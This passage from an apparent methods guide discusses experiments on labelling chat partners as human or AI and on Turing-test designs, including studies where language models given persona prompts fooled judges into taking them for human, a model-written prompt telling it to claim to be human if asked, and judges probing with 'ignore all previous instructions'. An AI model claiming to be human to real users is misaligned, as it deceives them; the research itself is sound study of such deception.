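Each row of the table is supposed to hold the replies constant. A live conversation doesn't allow this, because the label affects what participants type, and what they type affects the answers. In the cooperation game, for example, the bot keeps a running figure for its expected payoff, which starts at the level of mutual cooperation and falls when its partner's choices earn it less than expected. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the figure fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, and a lower figure makes the algorithm less likely to try for cooperation. So by the later rounds the two groups were not facing quite the same partner, and part of the label's effect may have come through the bot's own choices.

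That is a problem only if the experimenter wants to measure the effect of the belief alone, in which case they can remove the indirect effects by setting the replies in advance. An experimenter who wants to know what disclosure does in practice should count those effects.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues did this with German university students in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026). Each participant answered a series of increasingly personal questions and, after each one, read the partner's answer to the same question. Students in a laboratory had written some of these answers beforehand, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the rest in the voices of invented students. No partner was present, so nothing a participant wrote could change the next reply.

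In the part of the study that crossed source and label, the 334 participants felt less close to a partner described as an AI, though the label accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in closeness that the other factors left unexplained. Closeness still grew during these exchanges. Among participants who believed they had a human partner, PaLM 2's answers produced more closeness than the students' answers (4.48 against 3.85 on a scale of overlapping circles), apparently because they revealed more about their supposed writers. The drawback of this control is that the partner never reacts to anything. The method can't be used to study Weizenbaum's question about how long a belief survives, because people in ordinary conversation would soon notice that their partner was ignoring what they said.

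A simpler design uses a single row of the table. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. People described an emotional experience and rated the reply as more empathic and supportive if they thought a human had written it. The result held across different models, reply lengths and delays. Such studies can't show whether the label affects ratings of human-written replies in the same way.

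Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. Participants waited 60 seconds while either an AI or another participant was supposedly writing an answer. The 272 people in the analysis rated the response's empathy at an average of 9.15 out of 10 when it was labelled as human and 8.46 when it was labelled as AI. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study, which had 725 participants. The AI label lowered the ratings slightly, but they were still very high.

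### Why some labels have no effect

Other experiments have found no label effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers mainly from Stanford University gave Americans an AI-generated message about one of four policy proposals and told them that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or how willing they were to share it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the study had over 1,500 participants and 94.6 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the result.

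Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the same in real conversations. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued against it with facts. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The drop was about the same whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or to an "expert".

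These results are compatible with the earlier ones if the label matters most when people are judging the partner. A reader can weigh an argument or follow an explanation without knowing where it came from, but only a writer who has feelings can share the reader's. The medical study fits this pattern, since the labels changed ratings of empathy and reliability by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation but left ratings of how easy the advice was to understand unchanged. The second experiment by Festor and colleagues, with 500 participants, fits it too. The AI label lowered ratings of whether the adviser seemed to share the reader's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08 but had no significant effect on ratings of whether the adviser had detected them.

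The pattern has exceptions. The AI label also lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality in that experiment, from 3.91 to 3.60. People rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, perhaps because a headline gives readers little to check, so they rely on its source. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots weaken such beliefs even though people see them as AI, which suggests that the label can also make a partner less persuasive. Experimenters should therefore not assume that a label with no effect on one outcome will have no effect on another.

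For Weizenbaum's purposes, a false "human" label will probably affect the results a lot if the experimenter measures whether participants feel understood, and less if the measure is whether they accept what the program tells them. None of these studies measured how long people kept believing the label as the replies got worse.

### Telling participants what kind of machine it is

An instruction can be open about the machine and still change how people respond to it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, had people talk to an AI that offered mental health support. Some participants first read that it had caring motives, others that its motives were manipulative, and others that it had no motives. Psychologists call this priming. In one experiment, 160 people talked to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and in another, 150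 talked to a version of ELIZA. Within each experiment the program was the same for everybody. They rated it from 1 to 7:

| Program and rating | No motives | Manipulative motives | Caring motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3, empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| ELIZA, trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA, empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |

A single statement changed trust in GPT-3 by more than a point, but none of ELIZA's differences was larger than chance could easily produce. Participants agreed strongly that ELIZA was repetitive and often made no sense. These results seem to suggest that an instruction can change how people judge a competent partner's replies but can't make up for an incompetent partner, though ELIZA's ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that the manipulative description could hardly have lowered them.

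Weizenbaum's role-play instruction may explain some of this. Many people in these experiments questioned the program to see what it could do instead of talking about a problem, and Weizenbaum's instruction ruled that out. ELIZA might have done better with participants who had promised to stay in the role. An experimenter could test this by giving half the participants the 1967 instruction and crossing it with the statements about motives.

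Telling participants about their partner's motives can also affect persuasion, even though simply labeling the partner as an AI often doesn't. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some participants to see a language model as politically biased before it argued with them. Participants who received the stronger version of this treatment rated the model as less persuasive by about 0.31 standard deviations. People may care whether a machine is trying to steer them toward a particular view, even if they don't much care that the argument comes from a machine.

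### Participants who don't believe the label

A label can fail because participants missed it, forgot it or didn't believe it. Researchers often check only whether participants noticed and remembered it. At the end of the cooperation game, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked players to recall what they had been told about their partner. Ten failed, and the researchers dropped them and their partners, which removed 20 sets of data. The check shows that nearly everyone received the message. But players can remember being told that their partner was human without having believed it, so we can't tell from this check how many of the players who were told something false believed it.

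Failures of recall alone can be common enough to threaten a study. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 participants could not correctly report what they had read about the source. Removing them left 218 people in the human-label group, 268 in the AI-label group and 155 in the group without a label. If the groups started out about equal, they lost roughly 30, 14 and 50 per cent of their members. The group without a label presumably lost the most because it is hard to remember not having been told something. The people who remained in each group may have differed in attentiveness or in their attitudes to AI, so random assignment could no longer be relied on to make the groups comparable.

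For the second experiment, the researchers put the label on every page, with a small picture of a person or a robot. Recall failures fell to 103 of 616, and the label now had significant effects on two of the four ratings. The differences in the first experiment were mostly in the same direction, so its null result may be partly due to a label that was easy to overlook.

To check belief itself, researchers have to ask participants what they thought. Boissin and colleagues looked at the comments people wrote at the end. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent clearly referred to a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The word "expert" does not necessarily mean a human, so 45 per cent is fairly high, but the third who wrote too little leave the true share of believers uncertain. Even if only the 45 per cent believed it, and nobody in the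 AI group thought the partner was human, the full comparison would still have shown nearly half of the belief's true effect, so disbelief could have hidden a small effect but probably not a large one.

Excluding everyone who did not believe the label can create a difference between groups that the label did not cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of people are trusting and rate any partner 6 out of 7, while 30 per cent are suspicious and rate any partner 4, whatever the label. In the group told "human", the experimenter drops the suspicious people because they don't believe the label, so the average is 6. In the group told "machine", everyone believes the label and stays, so the average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4, or 5.4, which is 0.6 points lower only because of the exclusion.

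The bias arises because the rule removes different kinds of people from different groups. Kleinert and colleagues excluded six participants for doubting that the exchange was live, all from the part of the study in which everyone was told that their partner was human. Removing six people out of several hundred can't have changed the result much, but the same rule could determine the result in a study where a third of the "human" group has doubts.

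Comparisons between believers and doubters within a group are also hard to interpret, because the conversation itself may have shaped what people believed. Among people who talked to GPT-3, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found an average trust rating of 5.17 from those who afterwards thought it had caring motives and 2.38 from those who thought its motives were manipulative. That gap is about twice as large as the one between people who had read that its motives were caring and people who had read that they were manipulative. But participants reported the motive after the conversation, and a bad conversation may have led them both to distrust the program and to call it manipulative. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic the more they suspected AI had helped to write it. The suspicion may have lowered the rating, or a reply that felt cold may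 have caused the suspicion. Zhao found no clear relationship of this kind in a smaller sample.

The safest main analysis keeps all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they came to believe. This measures the effect of being told that the partner is human, which is smaller than the effect of believing it if some people don't. An experimenter can then estimate the effect of belief by dividing the difference in average ratings by the difference in the share who believed the partner was human. If the "human" group rates its partner 0.3 points higher, and 60 per cent of that group but only 10 per cent of the "machine" group believe the partner is human, the estimate is 0.3/(0.6 − 0.1), or 0.6 points (again with invented numbers). This estimate applies only to people whose belief the label changed. It also assumes that the label affects ratings only through this belief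 and never makes anyone believe the opposite of what it says. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, participants who realised the label was false gave low ratings because they resented the lie.

Participants who drop out cause the same problem as participants the experimenter excludes. Boissin and colleagues lost 47.5 per cent of participants in the expert group and 42.7 per cent in the AI group, so they repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. They still found no effect of the label.

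Preventing disbelief is better than correcting for it. Kleinert and colleagues kept participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds while the software supposedly found a partner, ran the study only between four and nine in the evening, when a live partner was plausible, and inserted pauses of 3 to 10 seconds before some answers. These measures should be the same under every label, or the experimenter will be testing the effects of delays as well as beliefs. If exclusions seem unavoidable, the experimenter can measure general suspicion with a questionnaire before anyone sees a label and apply one cut-off to all groups. The experimenter should ask about the partner itself only after the conversation and the ratings are over, since asking earlier tells participants that there is something to doubt. Every group should be asked, because some people who are told their partner is a machine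 will suspect it is a person.

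## Testing whether people can tell a machine from a person

Many researchers tell participants that a hidden partner may be a person or a machine and ask them to work out which, as in Turing's imitation game. The participant is the judge, and each hidden partner is a witness. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is human.

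These tests measure how often people mistake a given machine for a human and how often they mistake a human for a machine, neither of which Weizenbaum reported.

### How a session runs

The longest recent series of such tests comes from two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. For a two-party test, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once, as follows:

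1. The software randomly assigned the participant to one of five groups. One group served as human witnesses. The other four were judges, and each of these groups met only one kind of witness: a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA.
2. The researchers told the human witnesses to persuade the judge that they were human. A prompt told the language models what sort of person to play.
3. The judge sent the first message in a window that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Each side could send only one message at a time, and the software delayed the language models' replies according to their length.
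4. After five minutes, the judge said whether the witness was human, how confident they were, and why.
5. The participant answered questions about their age, education and experience with chatbots.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a test in which judges talked with a person in one half of a split screen and a machine in the other. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Each took part in eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a witness, and got no feedback between rounds. At the end of a round, the judge picked the human and moved a slider that ran from certainty about one witness, through a pure guess, to certainty about the other.

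Small details of the procedure can reveal whether a judge is talking to a machine. A machine is always available, for instance, whereas a person may take a minute to find. In the public pilot reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) therefore made judges wait for a machine as long as recent players had waited, on average, for a person. They still discarded 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the judge had met a machine in each of the previous three games, often when nobody else was online. Comments from players suggested that these judges had begun to assume that every witness was a machine. The researchers also dropped 11 games in which the judge knew the human witness personally.

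### What speaks for each design

A two-party test is easier to run because a judge who meets a machine doesn't need another participant to be online. It also resembles an ordinary online chat with a stranger and the situation Weizenbaum imagined. The judge reports whether they believe the witness is human, which an experimenter needs to know to follow how that belief changes.

How often judges take a machine for a human depends partly on how suspicious the judges are. A judge who says "human" every time, for example, will be fooled by every machine. The experimenter therefore needs a human baseline, which is how often the same kind of judge takes real people for human. A machine that judges accept as human in 54 per cent of conversations has done as well as people if the baseline is also 54 per cent, but considerably worse if the baseline is 90 per cent.

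A three-party test removes this problem because the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and has to choose which. If the two are indistinguishable, judges will pick the machine as the human about half the time. Judges can also compare the machine with a real person instead of their idea of one, which Jones and Bergen expected to make the test harder for the machine to pass. They note that judges in earlier three-party tests, which used older language models, identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

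In a three-party test, the outcome also depends on the person in the other window, and the judge has to divide five minutes between two conversations. The verdict is only relative, because a judge who finds both witnesses unconvincing still has to call one of them human. A three-party test is better for finding out whether people can detect any difference between a machine and a person, and a two-party test is better for finding out whether they believe their partner is human.

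### Psychiatrists and a simulated patient

Researchers ran controlled tests of this kind long before language models existed. Around 1971 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. PARRY searched each typed sentence for signs of hostility or goodwill and adjusted three numbers that represented its fear, anger and mistrust. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. Friendly or neutral sentences let the numbers fall. The program then chose a ready-made reply to match the current numbers.

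A chatbot's strange replies are easier to accept when it plays a paranoid patient, as PARRY did, or a psychotherapist. When one interviewer asked PARRY why people stared at it, the program answered, "What about my looks?" A reader could take this as evasive or offended, though the program had only selected a stored sentence.

In a November 1971 memo, *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues had judges rate the degree of paranoia in interviews with patients and with versions of the program, but didn't ask the judges to look for a machine. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf then asked whether experts could tell the patients from the program.

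Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype. The researchers didn't tell them that one was a program, because they wanted the interviewers to ask only what they would ask a patient. They then sent 100 randomly chosen American psychiatrists pairs of transcripts, one with a patient and one with PARRY, both by the same interviewer, and asked which interview was with the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, the researchers sent the same material to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

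The samples were small, and Colby and Hilf calculated that the true success rate for psychiatrists could lie anywhere between about 36 and 66 per cent. The design also favoured the program, because interviewers who suspected nothing had no reason to ask questions that would expose it, and the judges couldn't ask any questions. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that the judges would conduct the interviews in an ideal test, and that their 1971 program would fail it. The experiment shows only that experts couldn't identify the program from a conversation in which nobody had tried to expose it.

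In 1979 Jon Heiser, Colby and colleagues had psychiatrists question a patient and a newer version of PARRY themselves. The psychiatrists did no better than chance, as in earlier testing, but there were very few of them. The paper's subtitle mentions the limitations of such tests for judging a simulation. A program can give a paranoid patient's answers without having anything like the mental processes that produce them. This mattered to Colby's group because they meant PARRY as a theory of paranoia, but it matters much less to someone studying the judges.

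### People mistaken for machines

In the Loebner Prize, a contest held almost every year until 2020, judges talked with both programs and hidden people, whom the organisers called confederates. At the first contest, in 1991, a confederate named Cynthia Clay answered questions about Shakespeare so well that three judges took her for a computer. At least one thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Huma Shah and Odette Henry, who studied later contests, named this kind of mistake the confederate effect.

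In Jones and Bergen's two-party test, judges mistook real people for machines in a third of conversations. One judge was 100 per cent confident that a person was an AI because they answered slowly and wouldn't say where they had grown up.

Jones and Bergen argue that this error should become more common as machines improve. When machines talk badly, a judge can assume that anyone who talks well is human. Once judges believe that machines can talk well too, they may suspect a fluent person of being a machine. The human baseline therefore goes out of date, and experimenters have to measure it again in each study instead of reusing an earlier figure.

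The effect also changes what a result means in a three-party test. Each time the machine wins, the judge has mistaken a real person for a machine, perhaps because the machine was convincing or because the person was not.

### The San Diego experiments

For the pilot, Jones and Bergen recruited volunteers through social media and sent them to a public website. They analysed 4,730 two-party games, 793 of them with human witnesses. The machines were ELIZA and 45 combinations of language model, temperature setting and prompt. The software directed more games to the versions that were doing best, so the weakest prompts had only about 20 games each.

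Judges took the best version of GPT-4 for human in 49.7 per cent of games, the best version of GPT-3.5 in 20 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and people in 66 per cent. GPT-4's success rate depended heavily on the prompt, and was only 6 per cent with the worst one. Its best prompt described someone young and sassy who typed in lower case, spelled badly, knew little and had no particular wish to prove that they were human. Among versions that differed only in the number of spelling and grammar errors the prompt asked for, those with more errors usually did better.

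A success rate near 50 per cent may mean that the machine imitates people well, or that bored or hurried judges are guessing. To tell these apart, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA throughout their series of experiments, using a modern Python program based on the DOCTOR script. If judges can reliably identify ELIZA but not GPT-4, guessing alone can't explain GPT-4's result. ELIZA was meant to be easy to catch, yet it beat every version of GPT-3.5. The check is also lenient, because judges who can spot a program that keeps turning their sentences into questions may still miss subtler flaws. Finding out how subtle would require testing judges with chat partners that range from poor to good imitations of people.

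The 2024 test replaced the volunteers with paid participants who each played a single game:

| Witness | Judges said "human" |
|---|---|
| People | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% |

Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed because judges took it for human at a rate not detectably different from 50 per cent, while ELIZA's rate was well below that. That standard is too easy for a two-party test. Judges accepted people significantly more often than GPT-4, so as a group they responded to some difference, even though many were fooled. The paper's title, which states that people cannot distinguish the two, overstates this result. A later version of the study added GPT-4o with a persona prompt, and judges took it for human 77 per cent of the time.

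GPT-3.5's results show the risk of relying on small samples. The model succeeded in only 14 per cent of games with the pilot's best prompt, but in 50 per cent with a lightly edited copy of that prompt in 2024. The pilot figure came from just 28 games, and the participants and the version of the model may also have differed, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase was real.

Jones and Bergen compared two kinds of prompt in their three-party test, which they first released in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Both gave the model the game's rules, recent news and some facts that the human participants would know. The basic prompt added little more than an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The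 table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine over the person as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

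The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and ELIZA also depends on rules that a person wrote. That is reasonable if the question is whether the complete system can fool people. But Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt because it had done best in a preliminary comparison of five prompts and seven models. The 73 per cent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary prompt would do.

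Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in nearly three-quarters of its games. If they couldn't distinguish it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time, so the two witnesses evidently differed in some way that judges noticed but misread. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They also note that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

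Some programs can identify the human from the same conversations more accurately than the judges did. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on 557 of the longer pairs of conversations from the three-party test, asking which conversation in each pair had a human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, 78 per cent. The original judges had been right about 55 per cent of the time on these pairs. The persona prompt lowered Claude's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent and the human judges' from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero performed well on conversations that used the persona but less well on those with ELIZA, whose sentences don't resemble a language model's.

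Five minutes may be too short to tell whether someone is human, so Jones and Bergen ran another three-party test with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the persona prompt instead. The judges, again from Prolific, picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

Both persona-prompted models therefore still passed. But LLaMa and ELIZA, the only machines in both tests, each scored about ten points lower in the longer test than with Prolific workers in the shorter one. Either drop could easily be due to chance, but together they suggest that more time may help judges a little. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this can't be attributed to the extra time alone because the model also changed.

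### What judges look for

Few judges in these tests ask the kind of question Turing imagined, about chess, arithmetic or poetry. In the five-minute three-party games, 61 per cent of conversations involved small talk and half involved questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 per cent.

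The judges gave similar reasons. In the 2024 test, 43 per cent of reasons were about linguistic style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone, and 24 per cent were about social or emotional qualities, such as a sense of humour. Only 10 per cent were about knowledge or reasoning. Judges who thought a witness was human often mentioned informality, a plausible answer or a spelling mistake. Those who judged a person or a GPT model to be a machine often complained that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or had no personality. Informality could make a witness seem human or machine, depending on whether the judge thought it was natural or put on.

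In the 2026 test, the reasons associated with correct verdicts were how directly a witness handled questions and whether it lacked knowledge. One judge picked a witness as the human because it had made an error. The judges took ignorance as a sign of a human, much as a Loebner judge had taken knowledge of Shakespeare as a sign of a machine.

ELIZA sometimes won for a similar reason. Some of the judges who picked it as the human said that the witness was sarcastic, or that an AI wouldn't be so rude. They expected a machine to be helpful and polite like ChatGPT, and ELIZA wasn't. ELIZA's 23 per cent therefore partly reflects what people in the mid-2020s expected of AI, not just the share of judges who are easily fooled.

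The best way to identify a machine also varies between tests. In 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, one of the higher rates, but in the three-party test this was among the least successful strategies. The judges who did best there said something bizarre or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". These are only associations, since more skilful judges may choose different questions. To find out whether a question works, an experimenter would have to assign questions to judges at random.

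Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found that colloquial language misled judges more often than it helped them. They ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to catch the model because it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds of questioning. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In most cases the colloquial answer had come from the model. The judges knew how Finns talk but wrongly assumed that a machine couldn't talk the same way.

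### Other versions of the test

In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen also avoided hand-picking the prompt. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt itself. It wrote instructions to answer briefly, use everyday expressions, forget details, avoid lists and claim to be human if asked. The researchers added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer. Participants sent each question to both witnesses and saw the two answers together, so they couldn't identify the machine by its speed. Every participant was also answering another judge's questions at the same time, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

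Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other 3 as undecided because the judges were so unsure. Thirty-six judges are too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the two apart, and the study had no weak machine like ELIZA to confirm that judges could detect one. The prompt still bears on a remark Bergen made in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the three-party test. Bergen said that models could appear humanlike but might be less able to work out what that required. ChatGPT 5.2 worked much of it out from a short request, though the instruction about length may also have helped.

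The largest test was Human or Not, an online game that Daniel Jannai and colleagues launched in 2023. More than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in the first month. After each two-minute conversation, players guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, 73 per cent with a human partner and 60 per cent with a bot.

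Such numbers make the averages very precise, but they don't correct for weaknesses in the design. Players had 20 seconds per turn, which ruled out complicated questions. Jones and Bergen also point out that players had no fixed roles, so they spent part of their two minutes trying to show that they were human, and that the game didn't include a weak chatbot, which would have helped identify inattentive players. When Jones and Bergen used one of Human or Not's prompts with GPT-4 in their pilot, judges took it for human in only 21 per cent of 43 games, roughly half the rate for bots in Human or Not. The difference could come from the extra time, the judges or the particular prompt.

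In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) moved the test into a group chat. The software placed 17 people and 19 AI agents in rooms of four, with an unknown mixture of people and machines, and after three minutes asked each participant to name the humans. The people were 72 per cent accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mixture, because a judge who called everybody a machine would do very well in a room with no other people. When people labelled another participant as human, they were right only half the time.

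The machines in this test were also fairly easy to recognise. They ran on small open-weight models, wrote messages more than three times as long as people's on average, and sent about 3.5 times as many. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the machines. An experimenter studying social behaviour in groups would first have to remove these differences, for instance by limiting the length and number of messages.

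In the Personal Imitation Game, judges try to tell a person they know from an imitator. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) first had ten groups of three friends play it. One friend talked naturally, another imitated that friend, and the third had ten minutes to tell them apart. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing. The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the author's description of their life and personality, and an archive of 434,085 messages sent and received over about ten years.

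When this system competed with a friend who was imitating the author, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Against the real author, they picked it in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. The comments were more informative than the scores. Friends noticed that the system overused the author's favourite emojis and phrases, never pushed back against an insult, and ignored a mention of a trip they had taken with the author.

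These judges thought all the players were human. When the researchers asked them at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. The researchers didn't ask it after games played only by people, so nobody knows how many people would say the same about a friend.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, extends the method beyond conversation. In an earlier version, Mengmi Zhang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues had people and AI systems caption images, associate words, converse, name objects, estimate colours and predict where a viewer would look. Other people then judged whether each response came from a human or a machine. The machines often fooled these judges, but simple computer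 programs could tell the responses apart better than the judges did. The analysis by Hager and colleagues likewise found that a machine could deceive people while leaving traces that software could detect.

### Choices that change the result

The models in these experiments are already old. As of December 2026, models newer than GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 are in wide use. Judges might do worse against the newer models, or better if they have learned what to look for. Even with the same model, results can differ greatly depending on who judges, who the human witnesses are, and whether the judge asks the questions.

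Judges in the San Diego pilot became more accurate the more games they played. The machine will therefore have a lower success rate in experiments that let people play repeatedly than in those that let them play once, so experimenters should record the order of the games. General familiarity with AI seems to matter less than practice. Judges who said they knew more about language models did better in the pilot, but Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in 2024 or in the three-party tests.

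Sharing a background with the human witnesses may help more. Undergraduates were harder to fool than Prolific workers in every row of the three-party table, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could use local knowledge, such as where to eat on campus. But the undergraduates were also about 18 years younger on average and did better with nearly every kind of question, so local knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

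Researchers have paid less attention to how hard the human witnesses try. A person who gives one-word answers while waiting for the session to end makes any machine seem more human by comparison, especially in a three-party test. Wellyanto and colleagues paid participants in the all-human games based on whether they won, which gave them a reason to try. None of these studies tested whether such payments change the outcome. An experimenter could offer a randomly chosen half of the human witnesses a bonus for convincing the judge they are human, and could give some witnesses the same style advice as the model. If GPT-4.5's advantage disappeared against people who had read its persona prompt, it would have come from the advice.

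Judges who read a finished conversation have to rely on someone else's questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024), Ishika Rathi, Jones, Bergen and a colleague had new readers judge transcripts from earlier Turing tests. The readers were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, and they took the best GPT-4 witness for human more often than they did real people. PARRY's judges had a further disadvantage, because the interviewers whose transcripts they read weren't looking for a machine. A study could test how much a judge's success depends on asking the right questions by keeping the witnesses the same and giving some readers transcripts from suspicious interviewers and others transcripts from unsuspecting ones.

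## Scoring the judgments

Judges in the 2024 two-party test took GPT-4 for human in 54 per cent of conversations and real people for human in 67 per cent. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass, but another researcher could apply a different criterion and count it as a failure, so experimenters should choose the criterion before they see the data. Giunti (2026) separates the criterion from the verdicts in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*. The criterion is a statement about probabilities, such as "Judges are as likely to call the machine human as they are to call a person human", while the verdicts, such as 54 out of 100 for "human", are only a sample that gives evidence about whether the machine meets it.

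### Three criteria for passing

Some researchers count a machine as passing if judges take it for human 30 per cent of the time. The figure comes from Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, which he did not intend as a pass mark. The closest he came to a criterion was to ask whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man pretends to be a woman. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time can also clearly tell the machine from the human to some extent.

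In a three-party test, guessing would produce a score of 50 per cent, so that is a natural criterion. In a two-party test, 50 per cent doesn't represent guessing in the same way, because the score also depends on how suspicious the judges are. For example, if very suspicious judges accepted only 30 per cent of people and 30 per cent of machines as human, the machines would fall short of 50 per cent even though the judges couldn't distinguish them from people.

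The human baseline avoids this problem, but Jones and Bergen point out that the comparison may be unfair to the machine, because it has to deceive the judge while a person only has to be honest. Such unfairness would matter in a contest between machines and people, but not in a study of what judges believe.

The criteria give different results on real data. In the San Diego pilot, GPT-4 with its second-best prompt scored 39 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent mark but significantly below 50 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4 passed the 30 per cent mark and was not detectably different from 50 per cent, but scored below the human baseline. ELIZA scored 22 per cent and met none of the three criteria.

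### Separating sensitivity from bias

A pass or fail result does not measure how well judges can tell people from machines. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates that ability from a general tendency to answer "human".

Signal detection theory assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the witness seems, represented as a point on a line. Impressions from conversations with people form a bell curve along this line, and those from conversations with a machine form another of the same width, usually centred lower. The judge answers "human" when an impression falls above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias is the position of the cut-off.

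To calculate *d*′, we convert each percentage into a *z* score. This is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, so 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1 and 16 per cent gives about −1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(share of people judged human) − *z*(share of machines judged human).

The 2024 results give these values:

| Witness | Judged human | *z* | *d*′ against people |
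|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 1.21 |

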